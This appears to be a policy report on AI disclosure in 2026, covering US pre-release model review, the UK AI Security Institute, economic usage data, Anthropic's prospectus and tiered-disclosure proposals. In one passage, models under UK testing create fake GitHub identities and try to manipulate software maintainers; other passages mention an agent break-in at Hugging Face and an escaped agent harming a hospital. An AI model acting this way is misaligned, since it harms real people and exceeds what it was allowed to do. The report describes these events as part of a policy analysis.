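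In September, a month after officials finished the framework, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret but thinks the government could publish much more. For decades, US export rules have stated openly how strong a product's encryption must be to need review, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish which AI abilities lead to a review, along with yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. None of this would help a hacker. De Mooy also wants companies to be free to release a model when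 the review period ends, unless officials cite a legal power to stop the release.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. He makes the case at more length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because they let the administration set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when everyone else does. Conner sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat that OpenAI had in mind when it agreed to a limited release two weeks later.

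The administration denies this. An official said the White House does not provide approvals for AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report. The order's wording supports the official's statement. The export controls also came from a separate legal power, and the Commerce Department used them on models already on sale.

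OpenAI's account of its release supports Conner's view, because the company changed its plans when officials asked and then waited for them. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, reached the same conclusion as Conner in June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), so the judgment isn't confined to the administration's usual opponents.

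Just Security argues that the order cites no law that would allow compulsory approval, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and a company that wants government contracts and a smooth launch for its next model has good reasons not to sue.

The administration is right about what the order says, but Conner better describes how the administration treated two companies that summer. Those two cases do not show that every new model needs permission. The arrangement is also harder on companies than a license in one respect, because a licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal.

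The dispute also affects how much the government learns. A developer that expects a bad test result to prevent a launch has a reason to approach officials late and tell them little. If officials promised to restrict a model only for published reasons, they would probably hear about problems sooner.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. It covers a broader range of safety and security risks than the NSA's hacking benchmark does. It also publishes some of its findings, including unfavorable ones.

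In July 2026, the institute tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave them internet access and turned off important safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. For example, they created fake identities on the software site GitHub and tried to manipulate people who maintain software. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviors, so the total makes the problem look more varied than it was. Its researchers still do not fully understand why the models acted against real targets, and they are building controls to catch such behavior sooner.

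OpenAI's partners had been using GPT-5.6 since June, and Mythos 5 also had customers, so testing remains useful after release. The case also shows that government testers can cause harm themselves. Britain made the case public. In the United States, according to De Mooy, within days of the June order the administration instructed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

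In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying the model was available only to certain US organizations and the company was working with the government to widen access.

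American and British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so finding a flaw in London could help protect both countries. A second team also catches some of what the first one misses. If each team would find 80% of a model's dangerous abilities, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would find 96% between them. Real teams use similar methods and make similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Having fewer testers does reduce the chances of a leak, and a government naturally wants to protect its own hospitals and banks first. But it would be odd to give up the second check when both teams could work at the same time.

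### Countries that host no leading developer

Britain lost early access to a model despite having an experienced institute and close ties to American intelligence. Most countries have less expertise and weaker ties. Their officials learn about a new model from the developer, from Washington or from the news, and the September request shows that Washington can cut off information from the developer. If US officials take 30 days and the developer then releases the model to everyone, other governments get no advance warning.

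They also cannot count on access to the technology. The June controls applied to foreigners as a group, including those in allied countries. According to RUSI, decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics.

A large market such as the European Union can compel access by law because developers want to sell there. Its powers are weakest, however, before a model goes on sale. If a small country made the same demand, the developer might launch elsewhere.

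Smaller countries can still prepare to test a model on the day it comes out. LawAI, a research institute, reports that Germany has established its own AI security institute. Ten countries that each contributed four specialists could share a team of forty. A reliable assessment within a week of release would be more useful to a local hospital than press reports.

Governments can also test open-weight models on their own computers without anyone's permission. The best of these models are some months behind the leading closed ones, but attackers can use them with the safeguards removed. For a country with little influence in Washington, testing open-weight models may be the most practical way to start.

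### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, deals with how companies control their AI. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026 in *What's In A Name?*)

On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

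The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against. They could use that month to learn how a company works, but an early finding that its controls are adequate would mean little. The companies will also choose their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

Even so, auditors could fill a gap in the June process. Government testers examine one model for a few weeks, while an auditor who stays all year can see how a company uses its models before it considers releasing them. Officials would benefit only if they received the findings. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company could withdraw if an audit became uncomfortable.

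### What a test before release can miss

Pre-release tests often come after a model is already in use inside the company. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company offered it to partners on April 7. If the June order had been in force, a 30-day review ending that day would have begun 12 days after internal use did. A 90-day review starting on the first day of internal use would have ended on May 25, nearly seven weeks after the offer to partners. A government that wants to see a model before staff use it needs access during training, however long the review period is.

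The August framework may deal with part of this problem. Nolan cites an Axios report that developers' employees would have limited access to a model during the review. That would reduce the risk from internal use for a month. It would also take away a company's best research tool, so it might delay the review until it had a better model, or never offer its strongest model for sale.

Testing one model also gives little information about what many copies can do together. De Mooy thinks reviews should examine whole systems of AI agents, including the tools and data they can reach. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is an example. It involved a version of GPT-5.6, and Hugging Face announced it eight days after the model's reported approval. The agents had worked together in an internal test without the usual filters, and a review of the version meant for customers might never reproduce those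 conditions.

The current process is of almost no use to economic planners. A labor ministry cannot tell from a hacking score whether a model can do a bookkeeper's job, and the score is classified anyway. The Treasury helped design the framework, but its part in the order concerns cybersecurity, not wages or tax revenue.

Officials could use the same 30 days to run economic tests. With the limit of $150 per project that Fable 5 was given, running all 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index would cost at most $36,000, not counting the graders' time. A labor ministry could see the result up to a month before employers could use the model. Publishing the score would do little to help attackers, although a developer might not want customers to see a poor score before launch.

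## Economic data and financial disclosures

Until somebody runs economic tests before a model's release, planners must rely mostly on public data. AI companies publish some records of how customers use their models, statistical offices survey firms and households, and publicly traded companies must tell investors about their business.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic publishes regular reports on how people use Claude. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) says it aims to understand AI's economic effects "as early as possible", so that researchers and policymakers have time to prepare.

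*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic takes a sample of anonymized conversations and has Claude answer set questions about each one. Claude matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people in each occupation do. It also judges whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the user handed over the whole task (automation) or worked through it with Claude (augmentation).

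A conversation counts toward the occupation its task belongs to, even if the user doesn't work in that occupation. If a florist asks Claude to repair the shop's website, the conversation counts as programming.

To estimate how much of a job Claude can do, Appel and colleagues weight each task they see in the data by its importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeds. For example, a clerk might have two equally important tasks. If one never appears in the data and Claude succeeds at the other 70% of the time, the job scores 35%.

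In November 2025, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude's website, and about a third of conversations involved computer and mathematical work. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the share of office and administrative tasks rose three percentage points in three months, to 13%. A labor agency could take that as an early sign of change in clerical jobs.

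Relying on a single edition would be unwise, though. Automation rose from 41% of website conversations in January 2025 to about 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. A ministry that extrapolated the trend from January to August would have expected about 52% in November. Appel and colleagues suspect that new product features changed how people worked with Claude.

#### The June 2026 report

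For the latest edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day instead of for one week at a time, and recorded what each one produced. About 17% produced explanations and 15% documents or reports.

Tasks from better-paid occupations used more computing power, but they also took more human effort. In the top third of occupations by wage, users went back and forth with Claude 1.53 times as often as in the bottom third. Anthropic thinks this looks more like AI helping people than replacing them. It could also mean that Claude needs more correction on difficult work, in which case the human effort may shrink as models improve.

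Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 replies to usage records. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

These people are not typical workers. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. If 60% of computer and mathematical workers and 20% of everyone else believed AI could do most of their work, 32% of a sample like this would believe it, compared with about 22% of the workforce.

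#### What one company's customers cannot show

A statistician can correct for occupation, but not for the absence of people who never use Claude. The Index can also change because customers switch providers. If a bank moved its programmers to an OpenAI model, the Index would show less coding even though the same people were still using AI.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people directed Claude to do technical work, mostly programming. In sessions that produced code, software professionals succeeded 34% of the time on a strict measure and everyone else 29%. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer, which might persuade a training agency to teach accountants to direct AI rather than to code. But Anthropic does not know what happened to the work afterwards, including whether anyone used the code,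 and it left out automated runs with no person involved, which are a substantial share of activity.

Publication is voluntary and the timing varies. The March report came out 40 days after the end of the week it covered. In mid-November, Anthropic's web page for the Index still showed June 26 as the date of the last update.

Anthropic's own staffing may give an earlier hint of how AI will change jobs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that people use interactively. Few employers have as much access to AI or are growing as fast, so this is better evidence about which jobs will change than about when.

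### Official surveys

Government surveys include people and firms that AI companies have no data on. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The second question makes the survey one of the few official sources of forward-looking data.

Survey answers about AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. The bureau first asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking whether they used AI in any part of the business, and the share saying yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so a planner who combined the two sets of figures would overestimate how fast AI use grew. The European Union's statistical office asks only once a year, which makes fast changes harder to follow.

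The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the US unemployment rate within weeks, but its monthly survey does not routinely include a question about whether AI played a part in a job loss. Its detailed count of jobs by occupation appears almost a year after the month it describes and draws on three years of survey responses. If demand for translators collapsed, a labor agency would probably hear about it from translators before the drop showed up in its data.

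#### Counting layoffs caused by AI

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who give notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a reason. In the first months, no employer said it was. Some may have had nothing to report, but an employer can also describe a layoff caused by automation as restructuring to avoid bad publicity.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would go further. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, had hired or were retraining because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

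The question about unfilled positions may be the most useful part. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. A company with 1,000 employees that loses 10% of them each year and replaces nobody will have 810 after two years without laying anyone off. A count of layoffs would not show this decline, though school leavers would find fewer jobs.

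Employers would still have to decide what counts as "because of AI". A company might blame AI for layoffs caused by poor sales, since investors tend to prefer that explanation. The Labor Department could partly check the answers by comparing a company's hiring with that of competitors that use less AI.

### What companies must tell investors

A company has a stronger reason to be accurate when it sells shares, because investors can sue if it misleads them. US law concentrates on "material" information, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as facts that a reasonable investor would very likely consider important. Under a 1988 decision, courts weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against the size of its effect.

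As a rough illustration, a 10% chance of a model adding $50 billion to a company's value is worth $5 billion. That is 5% of a company worth $100 billion, and investors would want to know. For a company worth $3 trillion, it is less than 0.2%, and the company could plausibly leave it out of its disclosures.

To list its shares, a company files a prospectus that covers its finances, plans and risks. Afterwards it has to publish regular reports and announce certain events within four business days. An AI company can hardly describe its business without saying something about its models, because the business depends on them. But companies have no general duty to reveal every material fact immediately. A company can often withhold a fact unless a specific rule requires disclosure or leaving it out would make another statement misleading.

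#### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). It released the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, so the SEC had a draft 21 weeks before the public could read the filing. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after a record $81.3 billion sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

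The filing and its first amendment gave planners information about Anthropic's revenue, computing commitments and losses. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times the figure of a year earlier. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing. That averages roughly $45 billion a year and gives power companies and chip makers an idea of the demand one customer expects. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. These rentals suggest that Anthropic probably needed more computing than it had planned for.

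The filing also covers how Anthropic uses its own models. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic said in an amendment to the filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, so the public learned of a safety milestone from a document for investors.

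#### What the prospectus leaves out

The SEC does not check that a prospectus is accurate, as the cover of Anthropic's states. The standard form does not require test results on unreleased models, which a security agency would want first. A labor ministry would also not find the number of jobs that customers had cut.

Some of the figures can mislead readers without accounting knowledge. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz explains that most of the difference came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value.

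The risk warnings are the hardest part to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of them. Anthropic warns that misaligned models could undermine its safety research and that it may become worse at measuring how well its models behave. The State of AI, a website, argues that such warnings deserve more weight than a company's usual talk about risk because managers can be liable for them. Managers can be liable for false statements, but a company is seldom sued for warning too much, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. The warnings show that Anthropic considers these risks possible, but not how likely it thinks they are. However, Mowshowitz found that the filing played down the danger of human extinction.

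OpenAI has not listed its shares and publishes no such document. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but their AI work is part of a much larger business, so a development that Anthropic's accounts would cover in detail might not appear in theirs.

### Trading on early knowledge

Anyone who learns of an AI capability before the public can try to make money from that knowledge. In March 2026, for example, someone who knew what Claude Mythos Preview could do might have bet against companies whose software it could break into. Advance knowledge of the recent weaknesses in internet cryptography could have been worth even more, since bitcoin relies on one of the families of cryptographic methods that governments want to replace.

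Employees are best placed to do this. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. If Reuters' sources are right that the company paused its cryptography research in October, some staff already knew about the weaknesses on that first day of trading, two weeks before the public did. There is no sign that anyone traded on the information, and it may not have been material to Anthropic's own shares. But the case shows how easily employees can be in a position to sell shares while knowing something the public doesn't.

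US law restricts this in several ways:

- Insider trading rules forbid employees and others with a duty of confidence to trade on material information that is not public.
- The STOCK Act of 2012 applies the same principle to members of Congress and federal officials.
- Regulation FD stops a listed company from telling investors or market professionals something material about itself without telling everyone. It makes an exception for people who agree to keep the information confidential.

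Regulation FD does not prevent a company from warning a government agency, because officials are not among the recipients the rule covers. It complicates warnings to banks, however. Anthropic was still private when it gave JPMorgan Chase early access to Mythos, so the rule did not apply. If Anthropic gave the bank similar access today, it would need the bank to agree to keep the information from the bank's traders.

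Insider trading rules work best for shares in the company that the information is about. But a new model can affect other companies more, such as translation firms. In 2024 a California jury found a drug company employee liable for using his employer's secret to trade in a competitor's securities, but courts have had few such cases. An agency that receives early warnings could avoid this legal uncertainty by banning the staff involved from trading in technology companies and recording who knew what and when. Each extra recipient makes these measures harder to carry out, which is a reason to publish economic information to everyone at the same moment, as statistical offices do.

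### AI oversight as a disclosure problem

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, propose basing AI oversight on securities law. They think the risks come mainly from companies competing for markets rather than from runaway machines, and that courts, auditors and boards already know how to handle material facts. Under their proposal, companies that raise very large sums would have to publish accounts even if they stay private. The SEC would define which AI incidents are material, and companies would report those incidents promptly, as they already do for serious cyberattacks. Companies would also discuss AI risks in their annual reports, and the SEC would prosecute those that mislead investors about AI.

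The first change would help planners most, because OpenAI's computing contracts and revenue would become public too. The approach also has a means of enforcement that the new state AI laws lack, because shareholders who lose money have a reason to sue and can find lawyers.

Financial disclosure works much less well when the harm falls on people outside the company. Suppose an escaped AI agent costs a hospital $20 million and the developer settles for $2 million. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, about $68 billion a year, the settlement would be 0.003% of annual sales. Few investors would care, but other hospitals would want to know how the agent got in.

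A large enough disaster would be material to investors, but shareholders can lose only what they invested. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The public would bear the losses that shareholders and insurers could not cover, and a disclosure system designed to protect investors gives the company no reason to estimate them.

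The interests of workers and investors can be directly opposed. If a model replaced half the staff of call centers, its developer would report higher revenue, and investors would welcome it. A labor agency could learn something from the revenue, but not which workers had lost their jobs or where they lived. Strauss and O'Reilly accept that disclosure will not fix every AI risk. Their proposal makes sense as an addition to safety reporting, although they present it as an alternative to rules based on capability.

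### Which planners each source serves

Most of these sources describe the past, some of them very accurately. A smaller number say something about the future, with less certainty.

| Source | Period it describes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and productivity statistics | Weeks to a year ago | Budget offices and unemployment insurance funds, to check and correct their plans |
| AI usage records | One to several months ago | Training agencies choosing what to teach |
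| Hiring of junior staff | The recent past, with a hint of the next few years | Students, schools and employers |
| Firms' plans to use AI | The next six months | Labor agencies and employers |
| Computing contracts | Up to two decades ahead | Power and chip suppliers |
| Economic scenarios | 2030 | Finance ministries designing taxes |

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* gives conditional forecasts of growth, wages and unemployment in 2030. Its model treats each job as a bundle of tasks and lets users choose how capable AI will be and how widely firms will adopt it. If AI raises growth to no more than about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than any on record, society becomes much richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. A finance ministry could test a proposed tax against both outcomes, then use the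 newer employment figures to see which one the economy is following.

Contracts are a firmer guide to future spending than scenarios, but companies may not be able to fulfill them. Anthropic has contracted to pay $895 billion, more than 13 times its current annual revenue, and can do so only if its sales keep growing.

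## Who should be told what

Anthropic's computing contracts are useful to power companies because anyone can read them. US officials who test models before release may know much more about what those models can do, but their framework is confidential, so employers and schools learn nothing from the tests.

Safety officials can often act on information while keeping it secret. If they learn that a model can break into hospital computers, they can call the developer and the companies that supply the hospitals' software. But many different people and institutions make ordinary plans, including school boards, employers, students and foreign ministries, and nobody can brief them all in confidence. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 95% with 300.

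Secrecy is also awkward for planning officials who do have access. A finance minister who wants a new tax has to justify it, and few legislators would vote for it based on evidence they could not see.

Tiered disclosure, which gives different recipients different amounts of detail about the same facts, can reduce this conflict. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used it in December 2026, after learning through classified channels about the weaknesses in internet cryptography. Martin reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, refused to name the algorithms. But he told organizations that the official deadlines for replacing their encryption were not optional, starting with the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. He told the public that devices that update automatically would get the new protection without their doing anything. Most people therefore heard enough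 to know what to do next, though some organizations may have needed the name of the algorithm to decide which equipment to replace first.

### Sorting information by recipient

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detailed scheme for tiered disclosure. Developers would tell only governments how they build and use their models. They would share information about risks, accidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. In cybersecurity, for example, only governments would learn which data centers a company uses for training, but all three groups would learn how well the model can find and exploit software flaws.

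Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This would give companies a reason to join, because those that stayed out would learn nothing from their competitors' accidents. But the least careful developer may refuse to join, and it would miss the warnings it most needs.

Kolt and colleagues want the government recipients to be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them and stay impartial. Developers could also divide the information among agencies, sending the results on biology to a biosecurity agency and those on hacking to a cybersecurity agency.

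The scheme suits safety much better than planning. It shares usage trends and expected applications only with governments, although employers and training colleges would find these more useful than almost anything else a developer knows. A labor ministry would see them only if its government made it a recipient. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors were employed, and this may partly explain why the scheme protects commercial information so carefully.

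The boundary between the groups is also unclear, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more capable. A company that wanted to keep the technique from competitors could classify it as part of development.

### What to share before training starts

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they carried out their safety commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share more of the withheld information with trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things a company could disclose before it trains a frontier model.

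| Information | How outsiders could use it | Reason to hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers can reserve staff, and schools and job centers can prepare | Competitors could time their own releases to match |
| Computing power | Officials can see whether the model will cross a legal threshold | It hints at costs and performance |
| Training data | Experts can judge risks, for example from biological data | Private datasets are valuable, and some may contain copyrighted work |
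| Expected capabilities | Governments can prepare for new abilities and risks | Competitors learn what to expect |
| Monitoring during training | Outsiders can judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Details could expose security weaknesses |
| Data center locations and owners | Governments can check for hidden training runs | Attackers could choose a target |
| Security measures | Governments can see which companies need help | A full account would help a thief |
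| Who will test the model, and for how long | Outsiders can judge how serious the testing will be | Almost none |

Belfield suggests that companies tell the public only that their security measures are adequate and give the details to their home government. Belfield leaves open whether companies should disclose dates, computing power, data and expected capabilities, saying that they must weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. Planners would particularly want the dates and expected capabilities.

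Less precise information would often be enough for ordinary planning. A training college would benefit from knowing that a model able to do most bookkeeping will probably go on sale next summer, but it does not need to know that the model will finish training on March 14. Sharing the season instead of the date would also reveal less to the developer's competitors.

Officials can use some of these items to check others. Suppose a company reports that it will train a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time. That comes to about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the company has reported a total of only 10^26, an official can ask what the chips will be doing with the other two-thirds of that computation. Belfield would compare the size of the dataset and the expected capabilities in the same way.

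Sharing the details with "home governments" mainly helps the United States, where most leading developers are based. Labor ministries in other countries would have to plan from the public version, so they would not see anything a company removed from it.

### Announcing that a capability exists

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but they proposed transparency measures together in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). When a company first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, the public would learn that the capability existed. The company would not have to explain how it had achieved it, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

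Their main reason is that only AI companies and the highest levels of the American government might otherwise know about a world-changing capability, which they consider incompatible with a republic. They also want companies to publish the principles they train models to follow and their reasons for believing that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive parts of those reasons.

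Disclosing a model's capabilities without the methods behind them would resolve much of the conflict between safety and planning. Employers need to know what a model can do and what it costs, but rarely how its developer trained it. Customers would discover most of its abilities soon after release anyway.

As written, however, the proposal would do little for economic planning. Safety plans focus on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so a model that learned to do an accountant's job might go unannounced. Governments could fix this by adding a few realistic tests of ordinary work to the list.

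Hiding the company's name may also be difficult, because there are so few candidates. Kolt and colleagues note that readers can sometimes identify a developer from the tests it ran. For some discoveries, such as a weakness in a particular kind of encryption, just disclosing that the discovery exists reveals too much.

### Opening up the research

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, published a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to regulate frontier development jointly.

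The plan's most radical idea is total research transparency, which Ajeya Cotra of METR explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, everyone could see whatever an AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive material would stay protected.

Cotra supports the idea partly because of METR's experience with an earlier report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI. The evaluators had to show in advance why each fact they wanted to publish was relevant to that risk. They could ask about particular concerns but couldn't request a detailed description of how a company trained its models. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

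For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the answers. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed. This is good evidence that secrecy makes analysis worse, even when the analysts have access to the information. With open research, outsiders could follow up on things nobody had thought to ask about, and competitors' researchers could point out when a company was breaking a rule.

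The losses would be very large. Cotra acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, compared with 47% if inspectors published redacted reports instead, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside closed data centers and could not communicate with anyone outside. These are guesses by people who do not claim to be security experts, but they suggest that a great deal would leak even under partial secrecy.

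Without an agreement with China, the United States would be giving its research away, so neither the US government nor the companies are likely to accept the plan soon. Cotra expects a more limited system that relies on outside audits, the kind of work METR does.

#### Sharing internal models with competitors

Another 2026 proposal, internal model transparency, would require companies to share their models but not their research. Once a company used a model internally, it would have to offer that model to researchers at competing companies.

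The proposal aims to weaken the incentive to race. At present, a company that builds a better AI programmer can use it to build its next model faster, while competitors have only worse ones. Under the proposal, competitors could use the better one too. A company with excellent scientific data, for example, could combine that data with another company's programming model to build the best scientific AI. Each company would then gain less from automating AI research and might spend more on other things.

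The proposal could also improve testing. With access, OpenAI's competitors might have found problems in the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Governments would benefit directly only if outside evaluators also received access, which the proposal allows.

Requiring companies to share their programming models with competitors has several weaknesses. Companies that are behind would catch up, so AI progress as a whole might speed up at first. Programming models also earn a lot of revenue, so companies would have a reason to keep improving them even if they had to share them. And a company could formally comply while offering its competitors a weakened version or charging an absurdly high price, so a regulator would need enough technical skill to notice.

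### What disclosure can cost

Companies' most obvious worry is trade secrets. METR had to leave out most of its best evidence about Anthropic for this reason. Belfield replies that companies already hold the information they would be asked to share before training, so preparing it would take little work, and that they can send the most sensitive parts only to governments. Kolt and colleagues propose accident reports that describe what went wrong without revealing the model's design. These answers work well for methods but less well for plans, because a launch date is useful to a competitor even without technical detail.

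Disclosure can also help attackers. In their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point justifies continuing the research but not publishing the results immediately, because a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. Economic information carries much less of this risk, since a criminal gains almost nothing from learning how well a model does bookkeeping.

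News of rapid progress might make competitors hurry. If one company announces that AI has doubled the speed of its research, others may put more money into automating theirs. But the leading companies already use AI to write most of their code, so the announcement would not give them the idea. Secrecy can also make a race worse, because companies that cannot see what their competitors are doing may assume they are behind. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. It seems sensible to publish the pace of progress and keep the methods confidential, since the methods would help a competitor go faster.

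Companies may also exaggerate to impress investors, or report too little to avoid regulation. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal penalties for misreporting, independent auditors, and a deposit that companies get back gradually if they take part in good faith. Belfield's comparison of computing power, dates and data would catch some false claims too, although a careful company could report false figures that agree with each other.

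A duty to disclose test results may also discourage companies from testing thoroughly, because a bad result could be used against them in court. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting companies from legal liability that arises from their reports. This protection should be narrow. If an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital should still be able to sue, even if it cannot use the company's report as evidence.

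Finally, officials may leak what they learn or misuse it, for example by trading on it. Dividing reports among agencies limits how much any one official can reveal, but it does not stop an administration from using early knowledge to favor a friendly company or to keep a powerful capability for itself. Such abuse would be easier if fewer people knew, so wider disclosure is the better protection against it, as Ball and Kokotajlo argue in TIME.

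### What secrecy can cost

Secrecy makes claims hard to check. The December warnings about cryptography confused businesses (Geller, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms. The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that a widely used elliptic curve was broken, but added that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people.

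Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they spoke publicly, they would risk losing access to information about one of the most important events in their field. The best-informed experts therefore could not correct a mistaken report.

Outside teams can check a company's evidence without the company having to publish trade secrets. In the earlier example, METR's finding raised a skeptical reader's estimate of the chance that the speed-up was real from 4% to 25%. If a second team with an equally reliable method examined the redacted evidence and agreed, the estimate would rise to about 73%. This assumes that the teams' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic if both rely on the same company data. But agreement from a partly independent team would still be some evidence.

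People with access also gain an advantage. Employees can choose safer careers or move their savings before the public knows what is coming. Companies gain political influence, because officials who want to understand the latest models have to ask the firms they are supposed to regulate. Independent experts with the same access could give officials a second opinion, as Kolt and colleagues propose.

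Governments that received no classified briefing about the cryptographic weaknesses are in a similar position to the public and cannot tell whether the American advice suits their own systems.

### One finding, four recipients

If a company finds that AI has doubled the speed of its research, a security agency, a legislature, a budget office and the public would each need different information.

| Recipient | Decision | What it needs | What the company can withhold |
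|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency | When to test the next model and how well to protect the current one | The evidence, forecasts for coming models, and who can reach the weights | Customer data and most source code |
| Legislature | Whether to give an agency power to intervene | The estimate, its range, the starting point for comparison, and an independent opinion on the secret evidence | Training methods |
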